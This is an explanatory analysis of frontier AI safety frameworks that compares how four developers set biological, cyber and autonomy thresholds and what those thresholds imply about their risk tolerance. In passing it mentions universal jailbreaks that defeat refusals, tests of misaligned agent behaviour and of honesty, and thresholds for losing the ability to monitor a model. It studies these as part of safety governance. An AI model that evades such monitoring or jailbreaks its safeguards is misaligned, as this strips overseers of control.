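# Inferring AI developers' risk tolerances from their thresholds for biological, cyber and autonomy hazards

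## What the thresholds are and why people read risk tolerance from them

A frontier safety framework is a document setting out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for the ability to cause very large harms, and which protections it will add once a model has that ability. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, each of which describes a level of model ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards, restrict release or reassess the risk. For example, a threshold might be the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

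METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own frameworks, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds. The hazards they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta have all revised their frameworks in the past two years, and the revisions make the four texts harder to compare than their shared vocabulary suggests.

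### How a threshold works

The basic mechanism is simple. The developer tests a model, compares the results with the written description, and adds safeguards if they match. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a fairly explicit version:

1. Before release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, since the aim is to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the line.
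2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or outside expert opinion.
3. If the model has crossed, staff write a second report. It lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends for or against release, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

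In the second step, the group is supposed to weigh test scores alongside all the other available evidence, including how good the tests are.

OpenAI recently went through this sequence with its Astra model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the higher of its two cyber thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that by August 18 the company had paused two weeks of one kind of training and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

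The other three developers make this judgement in different ways. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds", which give early warning that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model a risk level, usually from tests of a version without safety mitigations. Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model has passed a threshold, and the company relies on written arguments about risk, which it publishes every three to six months.

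At all four companies, then, people inside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Two companies could word their thresholds identically and still act at different points if one interprets ambiguous evidence more cautiously.

### The documents and their levels

| Developer | Document | Version and date | Names of the levels | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Four named thresholds | Voluntary; company plans kept apart from recommendations to the industry |
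| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 | High, Critical | The company's own policy, now under revision |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | Tiers 1 to 3 | Written to meet California and EU law |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | The company's own protocols, with security levels recommended to the whole field |
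| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, April 8, 2026 | Moderate or lower, High, Critical | The company's own policy, for open and closed models |

Three of the four companies use the term "Critical", and each means something different by it. For OpenAI, a High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and the company must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A Critical capability opens a route with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development. Google defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path, which on its face is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. In April 2026, Google added the lower Tracked Capability Levels for harms that are significant but short of severe. So far it has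 set them for weapons and for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), but not for cyber.

Meta's staff first name a catastrophic outcome, then work backwards to the scenarios that could lead to it and the abilities each scenario requires. A model reaches a threshold when it would "substantially contribute" to one of those scenarios. In the earlier version that METR quotes, the model had to "uniquely enable" the scenario, which sounds much harder to meet. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the change, presents the new text as more rigorous. The change may also reflect a lower tolerance for risk, though one changed phrase isn't enough to show that.

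Anthropic's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is for cyberattack.

### Commitments, recommendations and legal filings

A threshold is evidence of a company's risk tolerance only if the company intends to act on it, so how firmly it has committed to each document matters as much as the wording.

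Anthropic sets out its policy in a table with three columns. The left column lists the thresholds, the middle column summarises what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the right column gives "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. At the threshold for novel weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around, but it plans protections at least as strong as the ones it already runs, extended to more kinds of use.

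This is a real change from a year earlier, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. But reading the right-hand column as a statement of what Anthropic itself will tolerate credits the company with a promise it has declined to make.

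Google makes a milder version of the same split. For each Critical Capability Level, it recommends a minimum level of security for the whole field, and adds that the recommendation has limited value if the field does not follow it. It may accept less for its own models, for instance where its security already matches what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI states its rule without this split. It does not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. However, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor.

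OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law obliges large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and the EU code asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so that older document is the better guide to what the company itself considers dangerous. That may soon change. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

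### What "risk" refers to

Risk tolerance is the combination of likelihood and severity of harm that a developer is willing to accept. Neither alone is enough to describe it. For example, a company might accept a one-in-ten chance of an outage that costs its customers a million dollars but refuse a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a pandemic. OpenAI writes that it considers the "scale and probability of harm". METR (2025) notes that no consensus or clear framework exists for deciding what combination of the two is too much.

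The developers also use "risk" for three different quantities. *Inherent* risk is what a model would add if released with no safeguards, say 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. *Residual* risk is what remains after refusals, monitoring and account bans, say 1 in 50,000. *Marginal* risk is what the release adds given what is already available. If a competitor already sells an equally able model with weak safeguards, an attacker turned away by the first model can use the second. Releasing the first model then changes the attacker's prospects very little, so its marginal risk is close to zero, although the world is no safer than before.

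A company that judges models by marginal risk can release one that a company focused on residual risk would hold back, even if both would refuse the same probability of catastrophe. Google lists the capabilities and mitigations of other public models among the factors it considers when deciding whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable. Anthropic has committed to reporting when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company.

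### Reasoning back from the line

The reverse inference uses the threshold a developer set to infer the risk it must have been willing to accept. People make the same inference about flood walls. Suppose a town builds a wall four metres high, and records show that the river rises above that height about once a century. An outsider can conclude that the council accepts roughly a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year, even if the council never discussed that number.

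A second town, on another river, might build its wall to only three metres. An outsider would have to account for other explanations before concluding from the wall heights that its council tolerates more risk. The river may reach three metres only once in five hundred years, or the wall may protect fields, while the first town's protects houses. The second town may also have measured height from a different zero point, or its engineer may have misread the records, in which case the council is running a risk it never agreed to.

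A higher wall suggests less risk tolerance, but a higher AI capability threshold suggests more, because the developer lets a model's abilities grow further before acting. The reasoning is otherwise the same, and Google comes close to endorsing it. Under its framework, a model that has reached none of the levels counts as posing an acceptable level of risk for development and release. Google therefore accepts whatever risk it would attribute to a model just below a level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google applies some mitigations even before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the inference has to account for the safeguards, because the company then accepts the risk that remains after they are applied.

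Outsiders infer risk tolerance from the thresholds because the frameworks describe abilities in detail but give hardly any probabilities. The developers mostly describe acceptable risk in words. OpenAI will "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google will bring it to "an acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends an argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to succeed. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but its published tiers describe only abilities. The passage of the EU code that METR reproduces also requires signatories to define their tiers by capability, and makes risk estimates optional. Someone who wants to know whether Meta would accept a greater chance of an engineered outbreak than Google would therefore has to start from the thresholds.

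The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four developers belong, compares these frameworks with practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security, where institutions also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Insurers and banks can consult long histories of loss, but there is no such history of AI-assisted pandemics showing how often a given level of ability leads to a given number of deaths. Each developer therefore relies on its own threat models, and two developers with the same risk tolerance can set different thresholds because they have different beliefs about attackers.

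The opposite can also happen, as two OpenAI documents show. The upper two biological tiers in OpenAI's governance framework repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, yet the newer document counts far smaller harms as severe. The company's risk tolerance probably doesn't change from one document to the other. If the same threshold can accompany two definitions of severe harm, a difference between two companies' thresholds may not reflect a difference in what they tolerate.

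## What each developer says directly about severity and acceptable risk

Outsiders only need to infer what developers don't state directly. The four developers say a fair amount about how large a harm must be before it counts, but very little about how likely such a harm can be before they consider the risk unacceptable.

### Severity floors

A severity floor is the smallest harm that a framework counts as severe or catastrophic. Of the four developers, only OpenAI gives figures for this floor, and it has published two sets.

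| Document | Smallest harm that counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence; no figures |
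| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm, with "significant" harm as a lower category; no figures for either |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm; no figures |

If "thousands" and "hundreds" mean at least two of each, the floor in the Preparedness Framework is 2,000 people or $200 billion. That is 40 times the 50 deaths in the governance framework and 200 times its $1 billion. These ratios are minimums, and would rise to 180 and 900 if OpenAI had 9,000 people and $900 billion in mind.

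These ratios are rough because the two definitions count slightly different harms. OpenAI's older document counts grave injuries alongside deaths, while the newer one mentions only deaths. An attack that killed 30 people and gravely injured 3,000 would therefore meet the older, supposedly higher floor but not the newer one. The omission of injuries is probably loose paraphrase, since SB 53, the California law behind the newer floor, counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The financial measures also differ. "Economic damage" would include the output a country loses in a week without card payments, whereas the newer definition refers to property damage or losses.

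The floors also imply different dollar values per death. Fifty deaths or $1 billion works out to $20 million per death, and 2,000 deaths or $200 billion works out to $100 million. The Preparedness Framework's wording is loose enough to fit anything from about $22 million to $450 million, so the exact figure means little. Still, financial damage has to be enormous before OpenAI's own policy treats it as severe. This matters most for cyberattacks, which usually cause financial losses rather than deaths.

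OpenAI can use both floors because the two documents have different purposes. The governance framework follows SB 53's legal definition of catastrophic risk and notes that the Preparedness Framework may use other definitions. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI selects the risks that deserve the most attention. A footnote explains that OpenAI set the bar high on purpose and that its safety work also covers many smaller harms. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because the risks didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and it now addresses political manipulation through usage rules and misuse investigations. The floor therefore limits what the Preparedness Framework governs and doesn't imply that OpenAI would accept a harm below it, such as 1,900 deaths.

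Anthropic makes the same division without the numbers. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the words, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and it deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, so this benchmark is at least a thousand times higher than OpenAI's floor of 2,000. But the benchmark applies only to novel weapons, and OpenAI also refers to millions of deaths when it describes the risk at its own level for novel biological weapons. The two companies seem to be worried about events of similar size in that area, despite their very different floors.

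Google's glossary defines its levels by "significant" and "severe" harm but doesn't define either word. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. At the lower Tracked level, it requires only an ordinary assessment of the remaining risk. An attack that killed 200 people could count as either "significant" or "severe" harm, and Google alone would decide which requirement applied.

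Meta applies four criteria before its framework covers a risk:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** the same actor could not bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or could do nothing to prevent them.

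OpenAI uses nearly the same list, credits Meta for part of it, and adds that the capability must be measurable. Only the second criterion is directly about severity. A harm that built up over ten years and killed a million people might well fail the fourth criterion, and Meta says it handles gradual harms through other processes.

Meta's examples are also less severe than its definition, which refers to devastating effects on humanity. Its cyber scenarios include "significant financial loss", and one describes attackers who hold a company to ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property. Such an attack might cost far less than $1 billion. For loss of control, Meta doesn't describe the final harm. It looks for the failure of particular controls, such as the ability to monitor a model in operation, and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow. A single severity floor for Meta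 would therefore be inaccurate for at least two of its three hazards.

### Accepting the risk that remains

OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after safeguards are in place if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It expects its staff to address every plausible known route to that harm. For deliberate misuse, they can argue that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, that monitoring will catch offenders in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Staff also set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which is the level of performance it must reach. Readers could infer a good deal about the company's risk tolerance from these thresholds, but OpenAI does not publish them in the framework.

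OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, formally accepts the residual risk and can act without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse the decision. The test's wording therefore constrains OpenAI less than it might seem, because the person who decides what is sufficient also runs the business.

OpenAI's rule is much blunter at Critical levels. It halts further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first, and OpenAI made the designation under the existing text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 per cent, which gives some idea of how much compute it will devote to safeguards.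 The acceptance rule itself may soon change. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). It aspires to make these documents full safety cases, but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

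OpenAI also says it adds a safety margin for uncertainty when it weighs residual risk. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI therefore tolerates less risk than its written thresholds alone suggest.

Google's rule varies with the type of risk. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google must judge the residual risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally. For automated AI research and misalignment, Google must also make this judgement before high-risk internal uses, such as having the model build security infrastructure, because a misaligned model could do harm without leaving Google. In both cases, Google can develop the model further without this judgement if it meets the security condition. OpenAI's halt at Critical levels is stricter on paper,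 since it stops development as well as release.

Google's central rule is circular, since it treats a model's residual risk as acceptable if Google assesses that its mitigations have brought the risk "to an acceptable level". Google says the relevant quantity is how much the proposed release would increase the likelihood of harm, and it lists factors that affect this, such as the size of the release and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It doesn't say how large an increase would be too large. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and says mitigations should be proportionate, to balance safety with innovation.

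Meta's test is more specific. Meta will deploy a High or Critical model only if mitigations reduce its risk to that of a model rated "moderate or lower", and a model gets that rating if it could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios. So Meta says it will accept about as much risk from a dangerous model with safeguards as from a weaker model without them. This makes it easier to infer Meta's risk tolerance from its thresholds, because the same threshold marks the risk Meta tolerates before and after mitigation.

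Meta also publishes numerical acceptance criteria, which the other three developers do not, but the numbers are test scores. One example uses BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Other examples cover the model's own conduct and require a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 per cent on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents. Meta says it may revise these figures and set stricter criteria for the biological safeguards where the risk is greater.

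Meta's numbers indicate how often it might accept a safeguard failing in a test, but they reveal little about how much harm it expects to follow. The 40 per cent score does not imply a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose an attacker needs useful answers to five separate questions, and each attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five at the first attempt is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. With three attempts at each question, the same score gives a chance of (1 − 0.4³)⁵, or about 72 per cent. Neither figure takes account of whether the attacker exists, can do the laboratory work, or gets caught.

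Meta's latest revision words its thresholds so that they are easier to reach, but it also weakens the responses they trigger. Meta changed the response at the Critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the High threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new wording alone suggests greater caution, but whether Meta's risk tolerance rose or fell overall depends on how well the mitigations work.

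Anthropic has no fixed standard of this kind. In each of its regular Risk Reports, it analyses the absolute risk that remains after mitigation and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of the policy, make the final decision. This approach sets no upper limit on risk, so Anthropic could accept a 1-in-10,000 risk from a model that speeds up medical research and refuse the same risk from one that only writes advertisements, without any change in its values. An outsider would need to know which benefits Anthropic counted before treating either decision as evidence of its risk tolerance. Google and Meta also weigh benefits, but Anthropic gives them a formal place in the decision.

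Anthropic comes closer to a standard for two of its four thresholds. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting its own recommendations to the industry on known weapons and misaligned AI. For known weapons, the recommendation is to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic makes no such forecast for novel weapons, and for automated research it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

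### Protecting the model from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The security a developer asks for is therefore another clue to how much risk it will accept. Google and Anthropic both refer to security levels from RAND, a research organisation, with higher levels protecting against more capable thieves.

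| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, recommended to the field | Level 2+ | Level 2+ | Level 3 for acceleration, Level 4 for full automation |
| Anthropic, recommended to the industry | Precautions against opportunistic theft; for novel weapons, roughly Level 4 | No threshold | Roughly Level 4 |
| Anthropic, its own plan | At least its current "ASL-3" protections | No threshold | Ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers |
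| OpenAI | High: a list of security practices. Critical: no standard yet | Same | Same |
| Meta | High: tighter access controls and security protections. Critical: tighter access controls, as far as practicable | Same | Same |

Google added Level 2+ to the RAND scale. It consists of Level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google is unusually open about why it stops there. It thinks the people who would gain most from help with biological weapons are unlikely to be skilled at stealing models. For cyberattack, it admits that well-resourced states might want the model, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. It concludes that higher security, with its "costs to innovation", is probably not warranted.

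This is about as close as any of the four developers comes to stating a trade-off outright. Google acknowledges the risk of theft by a state but judges that reducing it further would cost too much. For full automation of AI research, however, it recommends Level 4 despite what may be substantial costs. This suggests that Google would accept a greater chance of theft for a cyber model than for one that could rapidly improve AI itself. Google may also believe that stolen cyber capabilities would do less damage, so the difference isn't evidence about risk tolerance alone.

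Anthropic's recommendations look much stricter than Google's on novel weapons and about the same on automated research. Anthropic's own plan, however, describes ASL-3 as the protections it already runs, and in May 2025 the company narrowed the security part of that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. It argued that the main danger from biological misuse is large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats refusals generally) than through theft. Google gives similar reasons for thinking that theft is not the main route to a biological attack, but it includes insiders among the threats that Level 2+ addresses, without saying how sophisticated they would be. On this point, Google recommends something that Anthropic has explicitly excluded.

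OpenAI lists good security practices, such as multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits, and refers to general security standards. It doesn't say which attackers these measures should be able to stop, so nobody can place its High standard on the RAND scale with much confidence. Meta promises to prevent theft of a Critical model "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", but doesn't attach this qualification at the High threshold. Read literally, the policy lets cost limit security at the Critical threshold, where a theft would be worst. However, Meta also makes further development of a Critical model conditional on reducing the risk, with no commercial exception.

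Protecting model weights against theft serves no purpose if the developer publishes them. Google allows for this by accepting lower security where the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Meta also considers open releases, and says it would then test its safeguards against adversaries who can retrain the model.

### When other developers' behaviour changes the answer

All four companies take some account of what their competitors are doing, but the effect on acceptable risk differs greatly. OpenAI's clause is the best known. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own on the three conditions already described. OpenAI says it must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened. Because one condition is that OpenAI stay more protective than the competitor, two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting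 each other. Each would have to stay more protective than the other.

The formal clause limits how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but OpenAI may already allow for competitors, with fewer checks, when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. One factor the group considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models, and that part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that this factor changed the result.

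Google routinely considers competitors in its decisions on misuse, both when it judges residual risk and when it decides how much security is enough, and it attaches none of OpenAI's conditions. It does not list other companies' models among the factors for deployment safeguards at its research and misalignment levels, presumably because a competitor's model does not reduce the danger from a misaligned model inside Google.

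Reasoning from marginal risk can leave everyone worse off. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and any one model alone would raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by 1 in 1,000. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change very little, because four others would remain. So all five models stay on sale and the risk remains, though perhaps none of the companies would have accepted that risk if its model had been the only one.

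Anthropic tries to guard against this with disclosure. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors', how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It also requires approval from its board and trust when the marginal risk argument plays a major role.

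Anthropic's other commitments about competitors call for more caution. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay its own work until it can. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay its work. The evidence needed for the first commitment may be hard to get, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

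Meta has no clause that explicitly allows weaker safeguards because of a competitor, but the way it measures uplift may have a similar effect. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who use the new model and people who have only existing resources, including existing AI models. As other companies' models improve, the comparison group does better, and the measured uplift from Meta's next model shrinks. Meta's "net new" criterion counteracts this, because its baseline is what would be possible without any general-purpose AI. How much competitors affect Meta's decisions therefore depends on which comparison Meta gives more weight, and it doesn't specify this in the framework.

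### The missing probability

None of the five documents' rules for accepting risk gives a probability of catastrophe that the developer would tolerate. The law doesn't require one. SB 53 quantifies severity, but its only standard for likelihood is that a risk be "foreseeable and material".

Measure 4.1 of the EU's code of practice deals directly with acceptable risk, but it also lets the developer set the level. A company that signs the code must define its tiers, explain how it uses them to decide what risk is acceptable, and justify that approach. Estimates of risk are optional. OpenAI says that its cyber tiers incorporate such estimates, but the published tiers contain no figures for likelihood. It also says that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. An outsider could probably learn more about OpenAI's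 tolerance from this record than from the tiers.

Two companies could therefore publish the same severity floor and tiers even if one would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model contributes to 50 deaths and the other would accept only 1 in 100,000.

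## Comparing the biological and chemical thresholds

All four developers have a threshold for models that could help people with little expertise make biological or chemical weapons. Three also describe models that could help skilled people make weapons nobody has made before. The table splits each description into its parts. We call one threshold stricter than another if a less capable model would reach it.

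| Developer and level | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what | How much help counts | How bad the result must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Not stated | "Significantly help" | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon, start to finish | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
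| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them to do it | No separate test |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a novel threat, or let the model run the full engineering or synthesis cycle | Not stated | Enough to enable the expert, or to need no human | For a novel threat, comparable to a CDC Class A agent |
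| Google, Tracked | Low to medium resourced actors | Act out Google's reference scenarios | No generative AI | Uplift that creates a material risk | Significant but not severe |
| Google, Critical | Low to medium resourced actors | Act out Google's reference scenarios | No generative AI | Uplift that adds expected harm | Severe |
| Meta, outcome CB 1 | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex laboratory work, or make a weak attack worse | No general-purpose AI | "Substantially contribute" | Medium impact |
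| Meta, outcome CB 2 | Well-resourced, highly skilled groups | Obtain and scale up a dangerous agent, or upgrade a weaker one | No general-purpose AI | "Substantially contribute" | High impact, equal to known agents |
| Meta, outcome CB 3 | Highly skilled groups with extensive resources | Speed up development of a novel biological agent | No general-purpose AI | "Substantially contribute" | High impact, with new capabilities |

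The CDC is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its top class of bioterrorism agents includes smallpox and anthrax.

### Weapons within reach of non-experts

At the lower level, Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern almost the same kind of person, someone with some scientific training but no special knowledge of weapons. Google classifies people by resources instead, so the cases it covers can differ. For example, Google's threshold covers help to a trained virologist with a rented room and a few thousand dollars, while OpenAI's High threshold does not, because it concerns novices. A wealthy cult with no scientists is the opposite case. OpenAI and Anthropic cover it if its members have basic technical training, but Google covers it only if the cult's money still counts as "medium" resources.

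Meta sorts people by skill but does not define "low" or "moderate". *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports that an earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3 model used similar labels. Low-skill participants had no formal training, and moderate-skill participants had some training and practical experience. If Meta still uses the labels this way, its moderate group overlaps with the people Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

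The verbs in the two thresholds matter more than the descriptions of who is being helped. OpenAI's High threshold requires only that the novice can create the weapon, whereas Anthropic's requires help with both getting and deploying one, so OpenAI is stricter on that point. But OpenAI's model must *enable* the novice, while Anthropic's need only help significantly. If a model raised a graduate's chance of success from 1 per cent to 4 per cent, that would be significant help by most standards, but "enable" would be an odd word for it because the graduate would still fail 96 times in 100. Since each company is stricter on one point, the text alone doesn't show which threshold is stricter overall.

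OpenAI's governance framework shows more clearly how much help the company has in mind. Tier 1, which is below the High threshold, includes models that find relevant papers, give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshoot common failures. Tier 2 information resembles what a novice would get by talking to an expert, and a non-specialist would struggle to find it online or in manuals. So besides giving a detailed protocol, the model has to help the novice past the points where the protocol goes wrong.

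Meta includes a kind of help that the others don't mention. In one of its scenarios, a small cell that could already carry out a low-impact attack uses the model to make the attack worse. The cell doesn't have to make a better weapon, because Meta also lists knowledge of "operational methods" as a relevant ability. A model that helped only with planning could therefore reach Meta's High threshold while staying below OpenAI's.

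The severity requirements are harder to compare. In 1995 a cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Suppose a new model could guide a chemistry graduate to a repeat of that attack:

- **OpenAI:** sarin is a known chemical threat, so on the wording alone the model reaches High.
- **Anthropic:** the weapon needs serious potential for catastrophic damage. Given how high Anthropic sets the bar for catastrophe, the model probably falls short.
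- **Google:** the model could reach the Tracked level or the Critical one, depending on whether Google calls the harm "significant" or "severe".
- **Meta:** the answer depends on whether sarin counts as "medium-impact", a term Meta doesn't define.

Only OpenAI's wording settles whether a model that is unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology can cross the threshold. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons can do more damage, and it uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. The tests could therefore miss such a model even if it crossed the written threshold.

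In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research group, makes a similar complaint, arguing that Google's Tracked and Critical levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe".

### Weapons that need experts

Anthropic describes its upper threshold in the most detail. It envisages a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. With the model, it could do the specialist's part itself, from designing the agent through testing and formulation to dissemination. A model that excelled at design but couldn't help with formulation would not meet this description unless the team could manage that step unaided.

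Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording requires more of the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's models may already give significant uplift without being able to substitute for the scarce experts. The same model can therefore meet a test of significant help but fail a test of substitution when both are measured against the same baseline.

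The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new version considers only the replacement of scarce expertise and excludes other methods. For example, a model might make it easy to try hundreds of mediocre designs, so that a team could manage without an expert's judgement. Anthropic could reasonably count this as "functionally" substituting for the expert, but the wording doesn't require it to.

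The threshold also rests on a factual claim, that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to novel weapons. If materials or equipment were the main barrier, a model that removed it could be very dangerous without replacing any specialist. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) challenges a related assumption, that making biological weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge (skill that people pick up by practice and can't easily write down). One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case suggests that people with little training may need less help than the lower thresholds imply, though it is better evidence about known weapons than novel ones, since he was making something chemists already understood.

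A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved. The automated route also covers "regulated" threats, which can be well known. A model that ran a robotic laboratory and made a known pathogen would count as Critical, even if the pathogen were no deadlier than one a novice might make with help from a model at the High threshold. Automation removes the need for a skilled accomplice, and the machine can repeat the work. OpenAI does not specify how much harm this route could cause, beyond its general definition of severe harm.

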